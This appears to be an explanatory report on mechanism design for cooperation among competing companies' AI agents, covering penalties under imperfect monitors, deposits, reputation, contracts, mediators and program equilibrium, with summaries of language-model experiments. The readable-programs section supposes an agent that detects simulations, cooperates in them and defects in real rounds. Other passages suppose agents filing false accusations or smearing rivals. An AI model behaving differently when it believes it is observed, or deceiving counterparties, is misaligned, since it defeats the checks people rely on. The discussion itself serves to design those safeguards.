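Appeals help if they clear innocent companies more often than guilty ones. Suppose 5% of compliant acts lead to a penalty, and an appeal clears 80% of innocent companies and 10% of guilty ones. Then q falls to 1% and p to 18%, and any penalty between about 59 and 200 works. Appeal costs narrow this range a little. If an innocent company spends 5 on each appeal, the upper limit drops to 175.

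The protocol could instead require two monitors to agree before it imposes a penalty. If their errors were independent, the protocol would penalize 4% of violations and 0.25% of compliant acts, and a penalty between about 267 and 800 would work. But two monitors that read the same log will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second may add much less than it would if their errors were independent.

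A graduated scheme can replace a second monitor by counting findings over many interactions. Suppose that companies pay nothing for their first two findings in every 20 interactions and a single large penalty if they reach three. With the weaker monitor, a compliant company reaches three findings about 8% of the time, and a company that violates the rule every time does so about 79% of the time. The violator is therefore more than 10 times as likely to be penalized as the compliant company, up from 4 times. A penalty between about 373 and 530 deters even one violation in the 20 interactions, and a compliant company still gains by taking part.

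This works only if companies don't learn about their findings until the 20 interactions are over. A company that knew it had a clean record after 18 could break the rule in the last two without penalty. Many graduated schemes have this weakness, because a light penalty for a first offence encourages companies to commit one. Graduated schemes suit rules that companies often break by accident, where g is small and most early findings are probably mistakes.

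### Deposits and companies that can't pay

A penalty of 60 does little to deter a company with assets of 20. The company can lose at most 20, so with a 20% chance of being caught, it expects to lose only 4 from a violation that gains 10. A company close to bankruptcy may also risk the violation, even if it could pay the penalty today.

A deposit solves this by putting the money out of the company's reach beforehand. It also makes newcomers easier to trust, since a company loses its deposit if it abandons its name. Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable bonds as an alternative to entry fees, but note that bonds require a central authority to decide when a player has misbehaved, and that people on the Internet often distrust such authorities. An entry fee doesn't require anyone to judge misbehavior, but honest companies don't get it back.

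Deposits cost money because they tie up capital the company could have used for something else. If a deposit equal to the penalty costs a fraction r of its value per interaction, the upper limit on F falls from v/q to v/(q + r). With q and r both at 1%, penalties from 53 to 100 work. If r is 3%, the upper limit is 50, which is below the minimum of 53, so no penalty works.

The companies can spread this cost by using one deposit for many interactions, but the deposit has to be larger than a single penalty. Suppose A takes part in 100 interactions a month and monitors report at the end of the month. If A breaks the rule every time, it gains 1,000. With a deposit of only 60, it would almost certainly lose the 60 but keep the other 940. The monitors will catch about 20 of the 100 violations, so with a penalty of 60 each, the deposit should be at least 1,200. A deposit of 1,500 leaves some margin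 and, at a capital cost of 1% a month, adds only 0.15 to the cost of each interaction.

Slow detection makes deposits more expensive. If it takes three months to identify the company behind an agent, A can break the rule 300 times before anyone acts. The deposit then has to be about three times as large, and A can't get it back until three months after its last interaction. Identifying companies faster reduces this cost for every compliant company.

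A small company may find it cheaper to have a bank or an insurer guarantee the penalty. With a penalty of 60, a compliant company costs the insurer an average of 0.6 per interaction, and a habitual violator costs it 12. If both pay the same premium and the insurer absorbs the penalties, the violator keeps its gains and deterrence disappears. The insurer should recover the penalty from its client if possible and otherwise raise the premium quickly. Because its own money is at stake, an insurer may also inspect an agent more carefully than the auditors who certified websites did.

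### Who gets the money

If the protocol's operator keeps the penalties, it earns more by finding companies guilty. It should at least pay the judge the same fee whatever the verdict, but it is safer if the operator receives none of the penalty money.

The companies could divide the penalty money equally among themselves. This allows a higher penalty, because compliant companies get back on average what they lose to wrongful findings. In the case where 5% of compliant acts are penalized and no penalty worked, 20 companies could now set the penalty at 80. Each would expect to pay 4 per interaction and get 4 back. A violator would recover only a twentieth of its own penalty, so it would still lose 76, more than the 67 needed for deterrence. Friedman and Resnick point out that redistributed entry fees give players a reason to stay just to collect their share, and redistributed penalties would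 do the same. A company might also register idle subsidiaries to collect extra shares unless each corporate group is limited to one identity.

Another option is to pay whoever reports the violation, which gives companies a reason to look for violations that the monitors miss, but also a reason to make false accusations. Suppose that the accuser receives the full penalty of 60 and that judges uphold 5% of false accusations. Each false accusation then earns 3 on average. An agent can write one for almost nothing, so companies would accuse their rivals after every interaction. Compliant companies would face at least a 5% chance of a penalty instead of 1%, and no penalty would satisfy both conditions.

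A filing fee that the accuser gets back only if it wins can make false accusations unprofitable. With a fee of 4, a false accusation earns 60 with a 5% chance and loses 4 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.8. A genuine accusation with a 90% chance of success still earns an average of 53.6. But among competitors, the accuser may also benefit when its rival is penalized. If a successful accusation brings it another 20 in business, a false accusation makes a small profit on average unless the fee rises above 4.2.

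Paying victims only for losses they can document is safer. A company that claims a loss of 10 in a false accusation expects to receive 0.5, so a filing fee of 1 is enough to discourage it if it has nothing else to gain. The rest of the penalty can fund random audits, which don't depend on anyone choosing to accuse. Some victims won't bother to report small losses, so the audits have to make up for the missing reports.

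Chan and colleagues expect false reports to become harder to filter as agents get better at writing convincing ones, and they warn that attackers could flood a reporting system to divert attention from real incidents. They suggest applying identity binding to accusers as well. A company that has to put its name on each report and pay a filing fee can't send thousands of them for free, though a victim that fears retaliation may then need the intermediary to keep its name from the accused.

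## Leaving punishment to the other agents

Deposits and penalties work only if the companies can agree on who holds the money and who decides when a company forfeits it. Rivals in a new market may not trust anyone to do either. Each company can still choose how its agent treats a company that cheated last time, and the threat of worse treatment is sometimes enough to deter cheating.

The two companies that share delivery data each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After every round, the same two companies will deal again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose each builds an agent that plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever.

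The companies can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds, including the current one. If A always cooperates, it expects 2/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

By defecting, A gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so A benefits only if it expects fewer than one later round on average. In the more extreme game with payoffs of 100, 1, 101 and 0, a lone defector still gains only 1 but loses 99 in each later round, so a δ of 1/100 is enough to deter defection. A company that may go bankrupt, or that cares less about next year's income than this year's, behaves as if δ were lower.

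A known end date undermines all this. If both companies know that round 12 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Round 11 then can't affect what happens in round 12, so they defect in round 11 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people rarely behave this way until the final few rounds. But agents built to maximise profit might, so a data-sharing agreement should renew by default rather than expire on a known date.

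### Good and bad equilibria

The threat of permanent retaliation is believable because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium of the single round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with the general result that, if δ is high enough, companies can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good.

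According to the folk theorem, any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives every company more than its minimum payoff and δ is close enough to 1. A company's minimum payoff is the lowest that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the data-sharing game this is 1, because a company can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, with two companies, the theorem holds even if companies can make only threats that they would still want to carry out when the time came. With three or more, they needed a further condition, which lets the companies reward those who carry out a punishment.

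The theorem also covers undesirable outcomes. Suppose both companies cooperate for two rounds, then B defects while A cooperates, and the pattern repeats. A averages about 1.33 a round and B about 2.33. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection and δ is 0.9, A does better by accepting exploitation every third round than by departing. The companies could also get stuck at 1 each. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium however often the game repeats. The same theorem explains how sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war.

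Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without selecting it, which is another reason to publish a recommended strategy with the protocol.

### When the log is wrong

Suppose δ is 0.9, and the shared log records every defection but also records 5% of cooperative acts as defections. With a perfect log, each company would expect a total payoff of 20. With these errors, the total depends heavily on how the agents retaliate.

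| Rule | What follows a recorded defection | Each company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Both defect forever | 15.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | The other company defects once, and the first company then answers that defection | 16.9 |
| Limited punishment | Both defect for two rounds, then start afresh | 18.6 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but each agent ignores 40% of recorded defections | 19.4 |
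| Contrite tit-for-tat | The other company defects once, and the first company cooperates without answering | 19.6 |

Permanent retaliation does worst because the first false entry ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, won both of the computer tournaments the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But one false entry can lead the companies to take turns defecting for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, if errors are equally likely in both directions, two tit-for-tat players in a long game end up with the same average payoff as two players who toss coins, however rare the errors are. Here that would be 1.5 a round.

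Tit-for-tat has another weakness. If a company's rival plays tit-for-tat, the company would do better never to retaliate, because its expected payoff would be 19.1 instead of 16.9. But if the rival notices that the company never retaliates, the rival can defect in every round without being punished.

Limited punishment must last at least two rounds here. One round of mutual defection lowers the violator's payoff by 1, which is as much as it gained, and there is a 10% chance that the round never happens. Pavlov, a rule that did very well in evolutionary simulations, fails with these payoffs because it returns to cooperating after a single round of mutual defection.

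Generosity carries a different risk, which is that forgiving too often rewards defection. If agents ignore 40% of defections, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and gets back about 1.03 in the next round. At a δ of 0.85 it gets back only 0.97, so it does better by defecting every time. A company that overestimates how long the relationship will last can easily set the forgiveness rate too high. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat works very well against players that have not adapted to errors, while contrite tit-for-tat does better against those that have.

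Limited and contrite punishments both depend on a common log. If only one company sees the false entry, the other will mistake the punishment for an unprovoked defection. The log must also show who was responsible. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to actions that players can't see directly. Its central condition is that one player's deviation must not produce the same pattern of public results as another's. If A and B merge their data before anyone checks it, an error in the merged file could come from either. Logging each company's file separately removes the problem.

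### Victims who would rather forgive

After A defects, permanent retaliation gives each company 1 a round. If δ is 0.9, each can expect a total of 10 from then on, compared with 20 if they started afresh. So A's agent apologises and proposes a new start, which B's agent has good reason to accept. But if A could foresee this, the threat of permanent retaliation would not have deterred it. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can reach such an agreement within seconds, and A could defect and renegotiate again the next week.

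Shorter punishments weaken the temptation to forgive but don't remove it. The contrite rule removes it by making the punishment profitable for the victim, B. For one round, A sends accurate data and B sends nothing, so B gets 3 and A gets 0. If B forgave A, B would get only 2. The 3, 0 outcome is efficient, so no other arrangement for that round would be better for both companies.

A also has a reason to accept the punishment. If it refuses, it gets 1 instead of 0 in that round but still faces the same punishment in the next. Ignoring false entries, accepting the punishment now is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to A, and postponing it by a round is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. The punishment is also strong enough to deter defection, because A gains 1 by defecting and has a 90% chance of losing 2. A payment from A to B would work equally well if the protocol allows payments.

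### Changing partners

A company that deals with a different partner each day can't retaliate in person, so its partners need to know how it treated others. Their record should contain three things:

1. A permanent identity.
2. What it did in each deal, from a source other than the company itself.
3. The standing of its partner at the time.

Companies tend to leave out the third. Suppose C cheated last week, so B sends C nothing. A record that lists only actions shows B defecting, so B's next partner will punish B. B gains 1 by punishing C and then loses 2, so it would rather leave C unpunished.

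A rule based on standing avoids this. Every company starts in good standing and stays there as long as it cooperates with partners in good standing and defects against partners in bad standing. A company in bad standing recovers by cooperating for one round while its partner defects. With accurate records, the condition is again δ ≥ 1/2, because a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 if there is another round.

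The rule also deals with companies that never punish, which game theorists call second-order free-riders. In the data-sharing game, punishing is easy because the punisher saves the cost of sending data. It is harder when punishment means refusing to trade. Suppose a violator earns 2 a round from ten partners, 0.2 from each. If four of them keep trading with it, it loses only 1.2 a round, and those four keep their own profits while relying on the other six to deter cheats. Under the standing rule, a partner that trades with an excluded company loses its own good standing. The same rule applies to any company that then keeps trading with that partner, so no separate rule is needed for failing to punish non-punishers.

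Researchers disagree about how much of this history agents need. Tewolde and colleagues note that people seem to judge others mainly by what they did, not whom they did it to. They tested both kinds of record on six language models in four social dilemmas. The models collected 32% of the possible gain from cooperation with the simpler record and 23% with the one that also covered past partners' histories. The longer record clearly didn't help, though the margins of error overlap, so it may not have hurt either. It would probably be better to have conventional software calculate each company's standing and show agents only the result. This would also suit companies that don't want rivals to see a list of everyone they trade with.

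### Language models as punishers

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would spend tokens to punish each other. Seven agents at a time played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, so if all seven agents were in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for every token it gave. In the group with sanctions, an agent could also spend a token to either give another member one token or take three away.

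Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One of them, o1-mini, gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. The results for two others, o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini, each come from a single run.

The conventional models' success is weak evidence for or against punishment, because they rarely punished. GPT-4o never punished anyone, and Llama 3.3, the most generous model, punished about once for every 17 rewards. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design punished more often than they rewarded. The conventional models may just have been inclined to contribute. High-effort o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed.

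The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models may also have closed. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models of both kinds defected almost every time in single-round dilemmas. The only exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Costly punishment did even worse in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter goods for 200 rounds and gradually added programs that always cheated. When agents could spend 1 to inflict a loss of 3, honest agents earned a total of 685 each, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding. But if the agents had merely declined to punish, they should have done about as well as those without the option. They were already well behind in the first 50 rounds, before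 any cheating programs were added, so they may have been punishing one another or trading less out of fear. With one run per condition, some of the difference could also be chance.

Cutting off trade worked better. Agents that could see reputation scores and drop their links to cheats earned 1,352. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect with 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent wrote and scored assessments of the others, passed on gossip, and chose which links to keep. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

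| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Keeping an investment agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made most of the difference, and gossip added little. Ren and colleagues never tested reputation without severed links, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from them. The experiment also had no competing companies, so no agent had a commercial reason to lie about another, and about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. An agent that can damage a competitor's reputation with a sentence will probably do so, so the reputation record should come from checked logs.

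### When exclusion deters

An excluded company loses whatever it would have earned by staying. Take the earlier example, in which a violation gains 10, monitors catch 20% of violations and taking part is worth 2 a round, and let δ be 0.9. A company that is still taking part can expect 0.9/0.1 = 9 more rounds, so the expected loss from one violation is

0.2 × 9 × 2 = 3.6.

This is far below 10, so exclusion alone fails. A company that cheats in every round until someone catches it expects about 43 in total, more than twice the 20 it would earn honestly. The protocol designers can close the gap by changing any one of these figures:

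| Figure | Now | Needed if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 20% | 56% |
| Value of taking part in a round | 2 | 5.6 |
| Continuation probability | 0.9 | 0.962 |
| Gain from a violation | 10 | 3.6 |
| Penalty on top of exclusion | 0 | 32 |

The companies can combine smaller changes. If the monitors catch 40% of violations and taking part is worth 3, the expected loss rises to 10.8. They can raise the value of taking part by tying several services to one membership, so that a company caught falsifying delivery data also loses access to shared storage. Exclusion can also supplement a penalty. Without exclusion, and ignoring false findings, the penalty would have to be 50 instead of 32.

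Splitting the deals may be the easiest fix. Suppose the companies replace each monthly deal with ten smaller ones, each worth 0.2, and a violation in any of them gains 1. The relationship lasts about as long as before if δ is 0.99 for each small deal. The expected loss from one violation is then 0.2 × 99 × 0.2, or about four times the gain. This works only if the monitors check small deals as carefully as large ones and report before the next deal starts.

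False findings do a lot of harm when exclusion is permanent. If 1% of honest rounds lead to exclusion, an honest company's expected total falls from 20 to about 18.3. The deterrent also weakens, with the expected loss from a violation falling from 3.6 to about 3.1, because a company has less to lose. Excluding violators for only five rounds does less harm to innocent companies, but in the original example it cuts the expected loss from a violation to about 1.5.

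### Browsers and a certificate authority

Competing browser makers have punished a company this way. A browser confirms that a website is genuine by checking its certificate. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after verifying who controls the site. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Google required Symantec to record its new certificates in public logs from June 2016. In January 2017, the security researcher Andrew Ayer used such logs to find more certificates that Symantec should not have issued.

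Later that year, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that they would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec's existing system. Symantec disputed how serious the violations were, but it sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. By the end of 2018, Chrome and Firefox rejected the old certificates.

The public logs were essential because they let anyone find a bad certificate without relying on Symantec's account. The punishment needed very few participants. A website can't use a certificate that Chrome rejects, even if every other browser accepts it, so Symantec couldn't keep its business by relying on more lenient browsers. It also couldn't easily return under a new name, since a new authority has to pass audits before browsers will trust it.

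The browser makers still risked losing users by punishing, because users may blame a browser and switch if it shows a warning on a site that opens normally in another. The makers limited this risk by following similar timetables and giving websites more than a year to get certificates elsewhere. Even so, Mozilla postponed its last step by one release in October 2018, because over 1% of the million most popular sites still had the old certificates.

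Companies whose agents trade with one another will find exclusion harder to arrange. The browser makers didn't depend on Symantec for revenue, but a courier that excludes another loses the savings from their shared routes. If the two also compete for customers, a courier may gain more from its rival's exclusion than it loses in savings, which would give it a reason to accuse the rival falsely.

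## Binding agents with contracts, mediators and readable programs

Retaliation and exclusion deter cheating only if the companies expect to deal again. Companies that meet once, or that know they have reached their last round, need a mechanism that works within a single round. They can sign a contract that changes the payoffs, hand their decisions to a mediator, or let each agent read the other's program before moving. Any of these can produce cooperation in a single round of the data-sharing game, where a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0.

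### A price for defecting

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a company that defects pays t to a partner that cooperated.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and therefore dominant, when t is above 1. With t at 1.5, a lone defector and its victim each end up with 1.5. If victims can prove only half of all breaches, t has to be above 2 for cooperation to stay dominant.

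A fine paid to an outsider would also make cooperation dominant, but it would take money from the two companies. The contract only moves money between them, and neither pays if both comply.

The contract takes effect only if both companies sign. If B signs, A gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, but it isn't strictly dominant, and both refusing is still an equilibrium because neither company gains by signing alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that contracts and mediators can turn an outcome into an equilibrium whenever every party prefers it to some equilibrium of the original game, but that they leave the worse equilibrium in place. Two companies that have read the contract should have little trouble avoiding that equilibrium.

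### Promises without a signature

Each company could instead bind itself without waiting for the other. A could promise to pay B 1.5 if B cooperates, and B could promise A the same. If both promises stand, the payoffs are the same as under the contract with t = 1.5.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005) found in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that promises of this kind do not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a two-party game like this one, because each company picks the promise that suits it best. If B has promised 1.5, A can cut its own promise to 1.1. B still cooperates, since it gets 1.6 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, and A's payoff rises from 2 to 2.4. B has the same reason to cut its promise. The undercutting stops only when both promises reach 1, and then neither agent has any reason to prefer cooperating to defecting.

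The data-sharing table is a borderline case, and a small change makes things worse. Suppose a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3. Whatever B has promised, A can promise to hand B's payments straight back and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates. A will now defect whatever B does. B would get 1 by defecting as well, so it cooperates and gets 1.1, which leaves A with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. That is more than the 2 that A would get from mutual cooperation, and B could do the same to A. No pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is therefore stable. (In the original table this trick would give A only 1.9.)

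Mutual acceptance helps because B can turn down A's offer of 1.1 and hold out for a contract that pays both companies 2. For this to work, the protocol must not enforce any promise that the other side hasn't accepted. This rule also keeps the protocol from enforcing an agent's one-sided commitment to reject anything below 7 out of 10.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn by trial and error to maximize their own rewards. Before the game, an agent can propose a contract that moves rewards between the agents under stated conditions. The others can accept or refuse it, though their acceptance doesn't guarantee that the contract is fair. If the agents can observe everything relevant and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which each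 agent responds as well as it can to the others at every step) gives the highest possible total reward.

The bad equilibrium disappears because a proposer can always make an offer that benefits the other side, but the proposer can also keep nearly all the gain. In the data-sharing game, A could propose that both cooperate and that B pay A 0.9, which gives A 2.9 and B 1.1. Competing companies would do better to publish a standard contract with the protocol, or at least to take turns proposing.

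### A mediator that moves for both

A mediator is a third party that follows publicly known rules and decides for agents that choose to use it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) developed the idea in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*. In their model, a company can always play the game directly instead of using the mediator.

In the data-sharing game, the mediator needs to cooperate for both companies if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, it needs to defect on that company's behalf. The table shows what A gets.

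| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating always gives A a higher payoff than cooperating directly. It gives the same payoff as defecting directly in two columns and 1 more if B also delegates, so it is never worse than A's other options. The second part of the rule is essential because, if the mediator cooperated for a lone delegator, B could stay out, defect and collect 3.

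Mediation involves no payments, which suits companies that can't easily pay each other but limits what a mediator can do. Suppose sending data to B would cost A 1, the data would be worth 10 to B, and B has nothing A wants except money. A contract under which B pays A 5 makes both better off, as in a similar example from Tewolde and colleagues. A mediator can't help, because A loses by sending the data whatever the mediator does for B.

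The mediator must also be able to carry out the moves. It could be a program that holds both companies' files, runs the agreed accuracy checks and then releases both files or neither. This gives it an advantage over a contract that only penalizes defection, since an agent can still choose to accept the penalty or misjudge it. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, even though each breach carried a penalty. When two agents delegated a trade to the market's mediator, it exchanged their goods and neither could hold anything back.

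Language models sometimes get even a rule this short wrong. The six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested also proposed mediators for the four games. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposals in the game with the same payoffs as the data-sharing table and in one about trusting a partner with an investment. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Some of the weaker models also failed to delegate consistently once the group had chosen a mediator. Companies should therefore have people check the mediator's rule and have conventional software decide when to delegate.

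### Programs that read each other

Companies can also do without a third party's judgement if each agent can read the other's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out the simplest case. A and B each submit a program, and each program receives the other's text as input. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates if B's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If B submits the same text, both cooperate and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the companies play only once.

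Exact matching is fragile. Both programs will defect if one has an extra space or a renamed variable, or if one company installs an update a day before the other. Two companies that write cooperative agents independently will almost never produce the same text, so they have to agree on every character in advance. Companies that can coordinate that closely could probably sign a contract instead.

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. This looks circular when two such programs play each other, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. A theorem by Martin Löb resolves the circularity. He proved that if a formal system can prove "if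 this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

If a proof of the statement "both programs cooperate" existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. They can be written in different styles or by companies that have never communicated. A defector can't exploit either program as long as the formal system proves only true statements. Critch (2019) showed in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* that the result still holds when programs can search for only a limited time, if the limit is high enough.

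Simulation is an alternative that takes less computation. A program could simulate its rival's program and copy whatever it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its rival playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, every chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and each program along the chain copies that cooperation.

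Suppose A uses this program and B's program cooperates with probability c. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and B expects

1 − c + 2(ε + (1 − ε)c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

B's payoff rises with c whenever ε is below 1/2, so B does best by always cooperating. With ε at 5%, a program that always defects gets 1.1 and its opponent gets 0.95. Each decision takes 20 program runs on average, which may be expensive if each run calls a language model. Raising ε to 20% cuts the average to 5 runs, but a program that always defects then gets 1.4 and its opponent only 0.8.

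Both methods have trouble with language models. Nobody can search for proofs about how a model with billions of parameters will behave, and simulation works only if the model can't tell a simulation from the real thing. If B's agent can tell, it will cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real round and collect a payoff of 3. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that models can often distinguish tests from real use. The companies could instead have a short conventional program make the binding choice and use the language model for everything else. Rivals could then read that program without seeing anyone's model or prompts.

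### Enforcement and partial membership

| | Who enforces it | What the companies must trust | What happens if one of two companies stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A court, or software that holds deposits | The evidence of a breach, and the enforcer's power to collect t | Both play the original game and get 1 |
| Mediator | The mediator, by making the moves | That it follows its published rule and keeps their data confidential | It defects for the company that delegated, which loses nothing by having joined |
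| Readable programs | Each company's own program | That the published program is the one that runs | The readable program defects against a rival that shows no code |

Readable programs are hard to trust because a company can publish a cooperative program and run a different one. To rule this out, the two companies would have to run their programs on a machine that neither controls, or use hardware that certifies which program is running. Whoever operates the shared machine is then in much the same position as a mediator.

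With three or more companies, staying out of a contract can be profitable. Suppose three couriers could each spend 1 on a traffic sensor whose readings anyone can see, and each sensor is worth 0.6 to every courier. A courier that pays alone loses 0.4, so nobody pays. If all three sign a contract to pay, each gains 0.8. But if only two sign, each of them gains 0.2 and the third gains 1.2 without paying, so every courier would like to be the one that stays out.

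A contract that takes effect only if all three sign would remove C's advantage, since C would get 0 by refusing. However, C may not believe that A and B would stick to this clause, because they would still gain 0.2 each by signing a new contract without C. A mediator that pays for sensors only if all three delegate is more convincing if A and B can't withdraw and make other arrangements. Monderer and Tennenholtz looked for mediators whose results would survive even if several parties left together, a stricter test than whether they would survive one company leaving alone.

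An agreement that requires everyone to join is more likely to fail as the group grows. If each of 20 companies is independently 95% likely to join, all 20 will do so only about 36% of the time. Requiring only 18 of the 20 raises the chance of success to about 92%, but lets up to two companies benefit without contributing. When members can withhold the benefit from outsiders, as with private delivery data, free-riding isn't a problem, and each pair of companies can sign its own contract.

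### Contracts that language models negotiate

In the contracts so far, the agents have had one number to agree on. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that have to work out the terms themselves. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game in which two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a tile, a player gives up one chip of that tile's colour. The start and goal are green, and of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue chips, and each has 2 green ones. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. A player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

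In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and they can break these promises. A player that has already secured its own route has an obvious reason to break them.

The 80 boards put the players in different bargaining positions. On 20 boards, either player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only Red can reach the goal alone. Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models. Each model played against a copy of itself, with instructions to care only about its own score.

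Before the first move, the players could negotiate a contract in one of three forms:

- In a tile contract written as code, the players list the tiles that each will pay for on the other's behalf. Software makes the payments, and a player that can't pay scores 0.
- A tile contract in plain language covers the same kind of terms, but nobody turns them into code. A judge, which is another language model, rereads the negotiation at every move and decides whether the contract applies.
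- In a points contract, a player that reaches the goal gives the other up to 20 points. Software makes this payment at the end of the game.

| | No contract | Tile contract in code | Tile contract in plain language | Points contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint score | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Both players reach the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Both do better than they could alone (boards where only Blue needs help) | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
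| Players agree on a contract | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |

Only the tile contract in code clearly helped, and it didn't help every model. It raised the joint score from 52% to 82% of the maximum for the smaller Qwen model, from 66% to 90% for the larger one, and from 72% to 88% for GPT-4.1. The scores of the other three models, which were at least 84% without a contract, changed by no more than two points. In a version of the game where players could swap chips on the spot, the average rose only from 81% to 84%. Contracts seem to have been most useful where one side had to deliver first and wait for the other.

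The plain-language contract failed because it left players less willing to make further deals. The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, and the players negotiated about as many tiles as they did with code, roughly 2.6 per game. But on the boards where each player needed two chips, they needed four paid tiles between them, so most contracts left some deals still to make. Players with a code contract usually went on to make them, while those with a plain-language contract proposed about half as many. When a model declined a further deal, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for contracts in code. Both players reached the goal on only 46% of these boards, compared with 61% when they had no contract.

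On boards where only Blue needed help, the tile contract in code raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. About half of these contracts gave each side the same number of tiles, even though Red could have demanded more. Points contracts were much more lopsided, and in 39% of them only one player stood to receive anything. Red did better when it could see how much Blue depended on it. In tests with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when each player could see the other's position and 5.1 when neither could. A company that depends on its rival therefore has good reason not to reveal that dependence when they negotiate.

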